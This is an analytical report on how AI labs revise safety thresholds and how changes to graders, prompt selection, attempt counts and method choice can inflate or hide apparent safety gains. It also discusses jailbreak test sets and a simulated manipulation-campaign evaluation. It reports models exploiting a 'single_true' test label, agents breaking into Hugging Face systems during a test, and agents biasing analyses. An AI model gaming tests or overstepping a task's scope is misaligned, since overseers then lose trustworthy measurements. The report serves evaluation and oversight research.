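| Tacit knowledge | High | 80% | Experts' most common answers | 63.33% (90.00%) |
| TroubleshootingBench | High | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 experts | 48.44% (63.46%) |
| Viral packaging | Critical | 0.600 | Advice from staff and outside experts | 0.528 |
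| Protein function | Critical | 0.60 | Internal discussion, survey of 14 experts | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | Critical | 0.75 | Internal discussion, survey of 14 experts | 0.45 |
| Virus evolution (lower is better) | Critical | 9.40 | As above, plus a statistical baseline | 12.58 |
| Protein binding (retired) | Critical | 30% | Staff judgement, survey of 20 experts | 0.0% |
| DNA design (retired) | Critical | 90% | Staff judgement, survey of 20 experts | 11.27% |

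The choice of the 80th percentile affects how high the cut-off is. On the virology test, the average expert scored 22.1%, so a cut-off at the average would be about nine points lower. The 80th percentile is also imprecise when few people take the test. Twelve scientists took TroubleshootingBench, so its cut-off depends heavily on the two or three best scores, and a different twelve could have produced a noticeably different number.

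How OpenAI counts refusals determines whether Astra exceeds the cut-off on the tacit-knowledge test, which covers laboratory know-how that people rarely write down. Astra's raw score is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60, below the cut-off of 48. Counting refusals and partial refusals as correct raises the score to 54. OpenAI concluded that Astra was above three of the four High cut-offs and treated it as High as a precaution.

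The Critical cut-offs have weaker support. OpenAI writes that setting one is "difficult" for each of the three new tests, and calls its approach preliminary. It doesn't report what it asked the 14 experts or how widely their answers varied. If half of them had suggested 0.5 for the protein-function test and the other half 0.7, a cut-off of 0.60 would look reasonable even though the experts seriously disagreed.

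OpenAI does not say in the biology section whether the four High cut-offs match those in the GPT-5.6 card, so readers have to look up each one. Moving them would have little effect. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent and one GPT-5 model as High in 2025, and it is now considering retiring two of the High tests because models score so well on them. Only the Critical cut-offs could still change a decision, and most of those are new.

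The numbers changed here because OpenAI changed the tests. It retired two of its three Critical tests and added three others with their own cut-offs. Astra fell short of the cut-off on every test, old and new, so the replacement did not change the result. But these figures don't show whether Critical is now easier or harder to reach. The scales measure different things, so a score of 0.40 against a cut-off of 0.60 is not necessarily closer than 11% against 90%.

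The reasons for retiring the two tests are good. In the protein-binding test, exactly one of five candidate proteins worked, but OpenAI did not tell the model how many to look for. Some early versions of the model inferred the number from a label in the test software that contained the words "single_true". With that information, a model can guess the right protein 20% of the time, which is two thirds of the old cut-off. In the DNA test, the answer key consisted of another AI model's predictions, so a high score might have meant only that Astra had learned to copy that model's mistakes.

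OpenAI had been working on the replacements before it began testing Astra, but it doesn't say when it set the new cut-offs. The date matters because the framework defines an indicative threshold as one that OpenAI has "pre-determined". OpenAI also expects to change the methods and thresholds again as it learns more, which is reasonable for new tests. Outsiders will therefore need to check the next card's cut-offs as carefully as its scores.

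Even so, this is more than labs often disclose. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for biology and chemistry tests under which a lab would explain how its results inform decisions. A reader can follow that reasoning in OpenAI's table. In the same card's section on whether AI can speed up AI research, OpenAI writes that Astra scored 78.05% on a test of debugging real experiments and remained below the indicative threshold for High, but the text does not give the threshold.

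### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, the day before it released o3. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised a sharper focus on specific risks and "stronger requirements" for safeguards. The framework gives further reasons for the update, including more frequent releases and the prospect of models that need safeguards OpenAI had not yet had to build.

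An appendix lists twelve "key changes". OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels, saying they had played no part in its work. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a danger that can trigger safeguards. OpenAI said persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm, which is death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) described this as a shift from mandatory testing to voluntary consideration.

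Removing a category has a larger effect than raising a cut-off. With persuasion removed, no score on a persuasion test can trigger the framework's safeguards. By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, and Anthropic has thresholds for it in a separate compliance document.

The most disputed addition lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another company releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. In its list of changes, OpenAI presents the clause as a way to "clarify our focus on marginal risk", meaning the risk a model adds to what is already available.

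Fortune reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. The usual worry about such clauses is that one careless company could lead all the others to loosen their standards. OpenAI's conditions partly address this, because the last one requires OpenAI's safeguards to remain "more protective" than its competitor's. However, OpenAI judges whether the conditions hold, and "more protective" could mean only slightly more protective.

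Competitors can also affect the outcome less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. The framework does not require an announcement when this factor changes the decision, so a reviewer who looked only for public use of the competitor clause could miss its effect.

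### Was a change missing from the list?

On the day the new version appeared, a critic wrote that OpenAI had stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose) and had left this off its list of changes. Briefly's *OpenAI just gave itself wiggle room on safety* quotes the complaint.

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a beta from December 2023, OpenAI (2023) committed to testing models fine-tuned for the relevant type of misuse, as well as the base models, to find out what a determined attacker could get from them. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promises to test a version of the model that almost never refuses. It gives fine-tuning as an example of what it should do if it plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, which anyone could then retrain. A footnote adds that models fine-tuned from one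 below the High level will ordinarily need no further safety measures.

None of the twelve entries in OpenAI's list of changes states that it had narrowed its promise. The closest entry says that OpenAI would give "more detail" on how it draws out a model's capabilities and would consider a range of techniques, which a reader would take for an expansion. In OpenAI's defence, the list claims to cover only key changes, and testing a model that doesn't refuse may reveal most of what testing a fine-tuned one would. But the second point is an argument for making the change, and OpenAI could have included that argument in the list.

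The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the revision's new structure and its attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But it said the document "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

The framework names who approves changes to it. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposal, OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The leadership can also act without the advisory group. The framework has no similar procedure for indicative thresholds and doesn't identify who sets or approves them. So OpenAI may have no formal process for approving a change in the indicative threshold for High from 54% to 60%, even though it has one for changing a single word in the definition of High.

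Since 2026 OpenAI has also had a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations. The company notes there that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so a reader who finds a threshold unchanged in one document still has to check the other.

### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, ties dangerous capabilities to sets of protections called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, on May 22, 2025. Eight days earlier, it had changed what ASL-3 security required. The earlier standard was meant to stop most attackers, including employees, from stealing the model's weights. The new standard did not require protection against "sophisticated insiders", who included staff who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights.

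Anthropic left the capability threshold unchanged but made the safeguards it triggers easier to achieve just before they had to be in place. Critics objected mainly to the timing, and the same edit would have attracted less suspicion six months earlier. Protecting a model from people who need access to do their jobs is very hard, and Anthropic may have concluded that the old wording required more than any company could deliver.

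By then Anthropic had also dropped an older promise, made in 2023, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The definition was to include "warning sign evaluations" that would show when a model was approaching ASL-4. When Opus 4 came out, the policy contained broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed evaluations. Anthropic's main version history did not mention the removal of the promise, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. A spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated, pointed to an October 2024 revision, and rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked. Changes need approval from the board, which consults the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

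That guards against casual edits, but outsiders who want to know which promises have changed still have to compare long documents line by line or know that the marked-up copy exists.

Labs can also make small edits to system cards. In February 2026, days after publishing the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected its description of an earlier promise to write reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. The card had applied the promise to "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, and the corrected text applies it to "all future frontier models". Anthropic said it made the change to match the wording in the Opus 4.5 card.

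The extra word matters because a small, cheap model might one day outperform Opus 4.5 without being at the frontier. But Anthropic was correcting a quotation, and anyone can check the correction against the public original. The entry is also a good example of how to record such a change, because it gives the old words, the new words and the reason together.

The same card shows why Anthropic was losing confidence in fixed cut-offs. Anthropic had set scores on AI research tasks below which it could easily rule out the need for ASL-4 protections, and Opus 4.6 had "roughly reached" them. The actual threshold was much higher, a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The scores could not settle whether Opus 4.6 had crossed it, so the company relied on staff impressions and a survey, in which none of the 16 employees thought the model could replace such a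 researcher. Anthropic partly made up for the weak evidence by preparing a sabotage report to the standard it would need if the model had crossed the threshold.

Version 3.0 of the policy followed that month. It puts less weight on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports on all its models, and if a new model is significantly more capable, the company must discuss how that affects the last report.

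This makes the policy reflect uncertainty more honestly, but changes in it are harder to spot. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. With thresholds, readers could ask whether a model had crossed one. Now they have to ask how "low" differs from "very low", and whether "low" will mean the same thing next year.

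### When a model reached Critical

OpenAI's framework faced its hardest test in August 2026. If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, the April 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the level. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, at first because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. A significant number of Astra workloads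 were also paused, but those that met new security rules continued. OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, so at least part of the expected revision was still to come.

The large run restarted on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The card followed two days later.

The definition of Critical barely changed. OpenAI's 2026 wording omits "tool-augmented" from the description of a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws, but the company explains that it means a model with the right tools. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI carried out the halt it had promised, because "specified safeguards" can be read in two ways. The phrase could mean rules for particular workloads, which OpenAI had for the work that continued. It could also mean a general standard, like the one the framework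 sets out for High, but the August 18 and September 1 posts describe what OpenAI did for Astra and do not contain such a standard. OpenAI does not invoke the competitor clause in either post.

### A score in range, and no verdict

Anthropic faced a similar decision about influence campaigns that month but reached the opposite judgement. It has two thresholds for harmful manipulation. A Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the infrastructure work in a campaign that would normally take several skilled groups. To reach Tier 2, a model must be able to run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

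To test this, Anthropic gives a helpful-only model access to simulated social media platforms and tells it to run a campaign lasting several weeks. The model can create or acquire accounts, post, and track results, while the simulation bans accounts and limits activity as real platforms do. The campaign aims to lower turnout for a candidate in one scenario and to inflame divisions within a country in the other. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reports the median score, out of 32, at the hardest level.

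Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 on voter suppression and 28.5 on polarisation, up from 24.0 and 23.5 for its predecessor, Mythos 5. Anthropic writes that the new scores fall within the range associated with Tier 2, but the section reporting them doesn't give that range. Anthropic calls the result "inconclusive" because the test is saturated and because Claude simulates the targets, so success with them may not carry over to people.

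The second reason is strong because Tier 2 depends on effects on people, such as whether a change of belief lasts, and a score in a simulation can't establish those. Anthropic also published the scores and its reasoning, so readers can disagree. The version of the model that customers use refused to run either campaign.

Saturation is a weaker reason. A saturated test can't show how far above the threshold a model is, but that is little reassurance that the model is below it. Anthropic also knew before running the test that its targets were simulated, because it had used the same method for Opus 5. If no score could have shown that a model had reached Tier 2, the range attached to the test could only prompt further study, and Anthropic should have said so in advance. Anthropic says it is strengthening its safeguards and building a more realistic test.

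A stricter rule would also have drawbacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of attacks on known software flaws, but OpenAI suspects that the model had memorized some of them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one that it recalled. An automatic trigger based on this score would have relied on partly contaminated evidence. OpenAI's experts instead tested Astra on real products. After 29 hours, it produced a working attack on a copy of a browser that lacked some protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. OpenAI used its discretion to choose the more serious classification.

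So judgement can make a lab more careful as well as less. But the people exercising it work for the company that wants to release the model, and they make their judgement after seeing the score. A lab can limit this problem by deciding beforehand what it will do if a result is unclear. Anthropic did something close to that with Opus 4, when it applied ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them, though it had not determined that it did. It released Mythos 5.1 with the question of Tier 2 still open.

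## How can a change of method look like a gain in safety?

A lab that changes its prompts, its grader or its scoring rule between releases can report a better score for a model that is no safer. Simple arithmetic gives the size of the effect. (The figures below are illustrative unless they come from a named source.)

### Graders

Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe replies to 5% of the prompts in a test of 1,000, so 50 replies are unsafe and 950 are safe. The grader misses some of the unsafe replies and flags some of the safe ones. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of unsafe replies it catches. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of safe replies it passes. If p is the true unsafe rate, the lab will on average report:

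reported rate = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

The part before the plus sign counts unsafe replies caught, and the part after it counts false alarms. With Se at 0.90 and Sp at 0.98, the grader flags 45 unsafe replies and 19 safe ones, and the lab reports 6.4%. The lab then switches to a grader with Se at 0.70 and Sp at 0.99, which flags 35 unsafe replies and about 10 safe ones. The reported rate drops to 4.45%, although the chatbot has not changed.

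The change of grader lowered the reported rate more than a real cut of two fifths in unsafe replies would have. If the lab had kept the old grader and cut unsafe replies from 5% to 3%, the reported rate would have fallen from 6.4% to 4.64%.

The new figure of 4.45% is also closer to the true rate of 5% than the old figure of 6.4%. The new grader misses 15 unsafe replies where the old one missed 5, but it raises so few false alarms that the total is nearly right. A lab could honestly defend the new grader on those grounds, but the comparison with the previous release would still be wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader reports too high a rate when the true rate is below a certain threshold, because false alarms outnumber misses, and too low a rate when it is above. The threshold is (1 − Sp) / [(1 − Sp) +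 (1 − Se)], which is 16.7% for the old grader and 3.2% for the new one, so at a true rate of 5% the old grader's figure is too high and the new one's is too low.

When a harm is rare, false alarms can make up most of the reported rate. If only one reply in 1,000 is unsafe, the old grader reports about 2.1%, nearly all of it false alarms. Raising the grader's specificity from 0.98 to 0.99 and changing nothing else lowers that to about 1.1%, and a reader would conclude that the lab had halved the harm.

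A very low reported rate rules out many false alarms, because they would have raised the rate. But the grader could still have missed real failures, since a grader that never flags anything gives every model a perfect score.

Using the same grader for both models helps, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems on which attacks truly succeed half the time. The grader is right about 80% of the outputs from each, yet it reports success rates of 46% for the first and 60% for the second, because the mix of mistakes differs. The figures imply that it catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. The paper also cites a real case in which two automated graders often misread one of Claude 2.1's safe ways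 of responding as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models.

A lab that trains its new model to answer in a different style may change the grader's error rates even if the grader stays the same. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated safety graders with 6,642 human labels and finds that their accuracy varies with the model, the type of attack and the subject. It warns that a model can look robust because graders fail to recognise harm in its style of reply. The title overstates the problem for everyday testing, because people labelled only replies that another grader had already marked as harmful. This excluded the many plain refusals, which are easy to grade.

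If a lab has measured Se and Sp on a sample labelled by people, it can invert the formula to estimate the true rate, but it has to measure them for each model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when an evaluator measures the grader's errors on one model and uses them to correct the results for two. On a set of biology questions, one grader could barely tell right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3, but did much better for Qwen 2.5. Using the same correction for both models can then reverse their ranking. In the worst case Fiedler reports, the corrected estimates wrongly ranked the better model as worse, with high confidence.

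### Tests built from the older model's failures

Labs often build a new test from prompts that current models handle badly, because prompts that every model passes don't help compare models. Suppose an old model and a new model are equally safe. Each fails a fixed set of 100 out of 1,000 prompts, and the two sets are independent, so about ten prompts will be in both by chance. If the lab builds its test from the 100 prompts the old model failed, the old model fails 100% of the test and the new one fails about 10%.

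Rerunning the old model on the new test is the usual way to keep a change of method from looking like a gain in safety. It doesn't help when the test's prompts were chosen because the old model failed them, since the old model will fail every one again.

Rerunning the old model helps when its failures are partly luck. Suppose it always fails 50 prompts and fails another 500 one time in ten. It fails about 100 on a single pass. When rerun on those 100, it fails the 50 hard ones and about 5 of the others, so its failure rate falls from 100% to 55%. The new model's rate stays at 10%. The rerun removes the luck from the comparison, but the prompts were still selected because the old model failed them.

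Real models share many weaknesses, so the distortion is smaller than in the example. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 models in turn to filter the easy questions out of a test, then scored all 18 on what was left. Filtering with stronger models lowered nearly every model's scores. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest filter. But models built on the same base as the filtering model lost more than others, and the ranking changed with the choice of filter. Filtering also tended to keep questions on which human annotators disagreed. The same logic should apply to safety tests, but the sizes of the effects won't carry over, because these were small models from 2021 doing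 language exercises.

Testers can pick hard questions more neutrally. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) describes choosing among eleven benchmarks by a rule fixed in advance, using trial runs of three models left out of the final results.

### The static jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI built a fixed set of jailbreak prompts for the Astra card. Attacker models, including GPT-Red, wrote the prompts with instructions to get past earlier GPT models. The table gives the share of attacks that each model refused.

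| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 91.5 | 85.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 87.9 | 81.3% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 73.1 | 89.5% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 50.0 | 90.5% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 32.5 | 79.8% |

Astra's scores are all within seven points of each other, but its gains over GPT-5.6 Sol range from 32.5 to 91.5 points. Nearly all of that variation comes from how well the attackers' prompts had worked on the older model. The gain is largest in biology because the prompts there had worked so well.

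OpenAI clearly warns in the card that the older models' low scores are "expected", because the prompts were designed to jailbreak them, and that the scores don't represent real traffic. Two days earlier, in its announcement about Astra's safeguards, OpenAI gave the cyber result (91.5% against 59%) without this warning. The cyber category had the smallest gain, though OpenAI presumably chose it because the announcement was about cybersecurity.

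Half the prompts in each category came from a held-out attacker, which OpenAI had not used to produce training data. The results are good evidence against a different worry, that Astra had simply learned to recognise the attacks it trained on. Astra failed 2.7% of the high-risk biology prompts overall, so even if every failure was in the held-out half, it refused at least 94.6% of that half. The same calculation gives at least 83% for the cyber category.

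But the held-out attacker's prompts, though new to Astra, were also selected for their success against Astra's predecessors. A fair comparison would need attackers that spent as much effort on Astra as they had on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test is closer to that. The attacker reads each reply and adjusts, so it can look for weaknesses in whichever model it faces. Astra improved on that test too, though some selection may remain because the strategies come from OpenAI's earlier red-teaming exercises. In a separate test of whether models refuse requests for severe biological harm, the safe rate rose 5.5 points, from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.998 for Astra, which means failures fell from 5.7% to 0.2%.

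Astra is very probably harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. The static test shows that Astra withstands the attacks that beat older models, but not how much harder it is to beat with attacks designed for it. The test is fairer for comparing Astra with GPT-6 Sol, the cheaper model in the same family, because the attackers weren't targeting either model.

Other tests in the card have a milder form of the problem. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around the failures of existing models, and the distortion depends on which models those were. If the prompts came from models two generations back, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Astra was used to select them, and the comparison between the two is reasonable. The test for factual errors uses conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a mistake. One of its two measures is whether the new model repeats that specific mistake, so a new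 model that makes just as many different mistakes would do well on it. The other measure counts any error, which partly corrects for this.

### Categories and averages

A lab can also change its score by regrouping the results. In the invented stalking test, the chatbot failed 40 prompts out of 1,000, and 20 of those failures were in one category of 200 prompts. If the lab drops that category, perhaps because another team now tests for it, the failure rate falls from 4% to 2.5%.

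Merging categories into one score can hide a regression in one of them. Suppose a lab has 200 prompts about hate and 800 about harassment. The old model fails 10% of the hate prompts and 5% of the harassment prompts, for a total of 60 failures. The new model fails 20% and 2%, for a total of 56. The merged failure rate improves from 6% to 5.6%, even though failures on hate have doubled. Readers of OpenAI's merged score for hate and harassment can't rule out a pattern like this.

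Changing the mix of prompts can change a model's overall failure rate even if the test keeps every category. Suppose a model fails 20% of hard prompts and 2% of easy ones. It will fail 11% of a test with equal numbers of each, but only 5.6% of a test with four easy prompts for every hard one.

A lab can have good reason to remove prompts from a safety test. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activities from a published jailbreak study, which had reported success rates above 80% in that category. They judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Removing the harmless prompts would improve the test, but it would also make every model look safer. A lab that removed them and compared the result with last year's published score would report progress that hadn't happened.

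### Attempts and effort

If a model has a chance p of giving an unsafe reply on each independent try at a prompt, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that compared two jailbreak methods and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method had 392 tries per prompt, while the second was scored on a single output. With 392 tries, a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once.

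Changing the number of attempts per prompt can reverse which model looks safer. Suppose an old model has a 4% chance of failing on each attempt at any prompt, while a new model always fails on 6% of prompts and never fails on the rest. With one attempt per prompt, the old model looks safer, at 4% against 6%. With ten attempts, the old model fails at least once on 33.5% of prompts, while the new one still fails on 6%. Both sets of figures are correct, but the ten-attempt figures are more relevant to a persistent attacker and the single-attempt figures to an ordinary user who asks once. A lab that changed the number of attempts between releases would need to tell its readers.

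The amount of effort the harness allows also affects scores in tests of dangerous capability, where a low score is the reassuring one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Sol succeeded on 22.1% of the challenges in ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 30.3%. But GPT-5.6 Sol used far more output to reach its score, and GPT-6 Sol did better at similar amounts of output. The new model therefore looks less dangerous when maximum scores are compared, but more dangerous at equal effort. Readers can decide which comparison matters to them because OpenAI describes both results instead of publishing a single number.

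### Cut-offs inside the margin of error

GPT-6 Sol scored 79.2% on the tacit-knowledge test of laboratory skills, just under OpenAI's cut-off of 80%. With 60 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 69% to 89%. The score did not affect the model's classification, because OpenAI was already treating it as having High biological capability.

At another lab, the safeguards might depend on such a result. Suppose a model scores 81% against a cut-off of 80%, and staff then raise the cut-off to 82% because of a reasonable argument about the expert baseline, which puts the model below it. The data can't distinguish between the two cut-offs, so the choice of cut-off has decided the outcome.

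Repeating a test can also make a model look safer. A model whose true ability is exactly at the cut-off will score below it about half the time. If staff run three independent tests, there is an 87.5% chance that the model scores below the cut-off on at least one. Staff may then report only that result because they find it the most convincing, and they may have honest reasons for distrusting the other two.

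### Choosing the method after seeing the results

Most evaluations could reasonably be done in many ways. If a lab has two acceptable graders, two versions of the dataset filter, three ways to treat partial refusals, a choice of one or ten attempts, and a choice between reporting the average and the worst category, it can score the same model in 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 ways. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about experiments on AI agents, where choices of prompt, model, retries, answer parsing and metric multiply, and few have an obvious default.

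Choosing among scores after seeing them can make a model look safer than it is. If five methods each have an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the most favorable of the five scores will overstate safety by about 1.16 points on average. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes the same bias in approving model updates, where a score is unbiased for a model fixed in advance but the best of many noisy scores is too favorable on average. Trying several methods also raises the chance of a false positive in significance tests. If two models are equally safe and each method has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a significant improvement, ten independent methods give a 40% chance that at least one will. Methods applied to the same stored replies are not independent, so the chance would usually be between 5% and 40%.

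A change of method can look like a gain in safety even when nobody is dishonest. Statisticians distinguish deliberate "p-hacking", trying analyses until one gives the wanted result, from the "garden of forking paths", in which a researcher makes a series of reasonable choices but would have chosen differently had the data looked different. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) notes that both raise the rate of false findings. It also reports that AI agents given a belief at the start of an analysis tended to explore the data and then settle on final analyses that agreed with it. A lab therefore can't assume that handing its evaluation analysis to agents removes the bias. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) adds that researchers rarely list the decisions behind a result, such as which data they excluded. Without that list, readers can't tell how many other analyses were possible.

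OpenAI's length adjustment for HealthBench turned a decline between two releases into a small improvement. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the raw score on the main version of the test fell from 58.4 to 55.6, while the adjusted score rose from 56.5 to 57.0.

OpenAI had published the length penalty two months before the GPT-5.6 card, which makes it less likely that the lab chose the adjusted score because it looked better. If the adjustment had first appeared in July, next to a falling raw score, readers would have had good reason to be suspicious.

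### When the change hides progress

Each of these mechanisms can also make a gain in safety look like a loss. Suppose the lab replaces the lenient grader described at the start with the strict one, in the same release that cuts the actual rate of unsafe replies from 5% to 3%. The reported rate rises from 4.45% to 4.64%, even though the chatbot is safer and the test is more sensitive.

Selection can also make the new model look less safe. Before a release, staff attack the new model harder than any other and may save the prompts that succeed. In the independent case above, a test made from those prompts would show the new model failing 100% of the time and the old one failing 10%. A lab that tests its newest model most aggressively could therefore appear to have the worst safety trend.

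False alarms set a minimum for the reported failure rate. With Sp at 0.98, a perfectly safe model still appears to fail 2% of the time, and safety training can't lower that figure. The minimum rises with repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe replies and an attacker gets 50 tries, a perfectly safe model has a 39.5% chance of being flagged at least once. OpenAI alludes to this in the GPT-5.6 card, where it writes that both the model and the grader have to be robust when the attacker's budget is high. If OpenAI later fixed the grader's false alarms, the resulting jump in scores would also be an instrument effect.

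A lab worried about its reputation may notice and investigate changes of method that make its models look less safe, but accept those that make them look safer. The published results would then be biased towards apparent progress, even if the original changes favoured neither result overall.

### Accident, selective choice and intent

An inflated gain can come from a mistake, a biased choice among reasonable methods, or an attempt to mislead. The published table can look identical in all three cases because the difference lies in what happened inside the lab.

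An accident leaves a fault that somebody can find and reproduce, such as a wrong setting or a broken script. The fault is no more likely to favour the new model than the old one, and staff usually correct it once they know. OpenAI's dated correction of Astra's misconfigured HealthBench runs fits this description.

If a lab chose its method for the results it gave, the lab's files will hold more results than its system card reports. A reviewer would find runs with other graders or filters, dated before the lab settled on its method, and an explanation for the method written only after the results were in. A plan written beforehand is the best evidence against selective choice. Reuel and colleagues ask evaluation developers whether they published or timestamped their criteria for including and excluding tasks before they built the test. McCaslin and colleagues want labs to state which results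 would have changed their conclusion. They give full credit only to reports that disclose whether the lab registered these criteria in advance, in public or with a credible third party, partly because commercial pressure may tempt a lab to change them later.

Intent is harder to establish because it concerns what people knew. The evidence would be messages showing that staff made a change because it would make the model look better, or that they knew it would and didn't say so. Deleted runs or an instruction to leave out a warning would also suggest intent. A missing warning alone is weak evidence. The cyber figure in OpenAI's announcement lacked one, but OpenAI published the warning in full two days later, which makes concealment less likely.

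Many changes taken together can reveal a bias that no single change would. If changes were neutral, about half should favour the newer model, and the chance of nine or more out of ten doing so would be about 1%. Even that would not prove that the lab chose changes because they favoured the newer model, since some honest reasons for changing a test lean one way. Replacing a saturated test tends to lower scores, and removing harmless prompts that graders had counted as harmful tends to raise them. A reviewer would need to compare each change with others made for the same reason, and to know which changes the lab considered and rejected.

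## How far do scores move when the model stays the same and the test changes?

Measured shifts in score range from a fraction of a point to more than 80 points. The largest come from public leaderboards, where outsiders can download old runs and score them again. The shifts in the labs' own reports are mostly smaller, but so are the differences between recent models. A half-point shift can be as large as the improvement a lab announces.

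### Runs that nobody graded

The 13-point gap between two customer-service agents, which Liu traced to the grading software, comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many models through the same tests and releases the records. The test was TAU-bench Airline, in which an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models in two set-ups. Tool-Calling is software written for this test, and Generalist is software meant to work on any test. Liu looked at the 41 tasks, out of 50, whose reference solution reads or changes the airline's database. On these tasks, eight of the nine models scored lower with Generalist than with Tool-Calling.

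TAU-bench grades a conversation only if the agent hands the customer over to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist agent often sent a closing message and quit before either happened. The grader ran on 98% of the Tool-Calling agent's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist agent's, and ungraded conversations counted as failures.

Liu replayed the agspents' actions from HAL's archives through the same version of the airline database and applied the test's own pass rule, without running any model again. Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, level with Tool-Calling, but the gain varied by model. GPT-4.1 gained 7 points, while o4-mini gained 20 and went from two points behind GPT-4.1 to 11 points ahead. Each model had only 40 to 82 conversations, so gaps of a few points mean little. Among the 27 archived runs of the two set-ups, the correction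 reversed the order of 48 of the 351 possible pairs.

Most of Generalist's gain came from tasks where the agent only has to look something up. TAU-bench passes any conversation on these tasks that leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would pass. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist's accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%. These extra passes are reliable, because each record contains the required change. The tie with Tool-Calling is still fair, since Tool-Calling had benefited from the same lenient rule all along.

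HAL had two other faults. In 70 of 134 runs, it reported exactly twice the real usage, so a run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. The second fault matters more to anyone who re-scores old runs. The grader checks a result by replaying the correct actions, and the software saved these in the same list as the agent's own. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. The complete correct solution appeared in 58 records where the agent had used no tools.

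This fault also caused an error in the first version of Liu's audit. Liu searched for the grader's actions only at the end of each record, missed 73 conversations where they appeared in the middle, and later published a correction. HAL's maintainers reproduced all three faults within five weeks and put warnings on the leaderboard, but they have not changed the archived scores.

### Old runs under new rules

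For τ²-bench, Liu installed four versions of the grading software and scored the same saved conversations with each. Liu also swapped the grading code and the task data separately to see which caused a change in scores.

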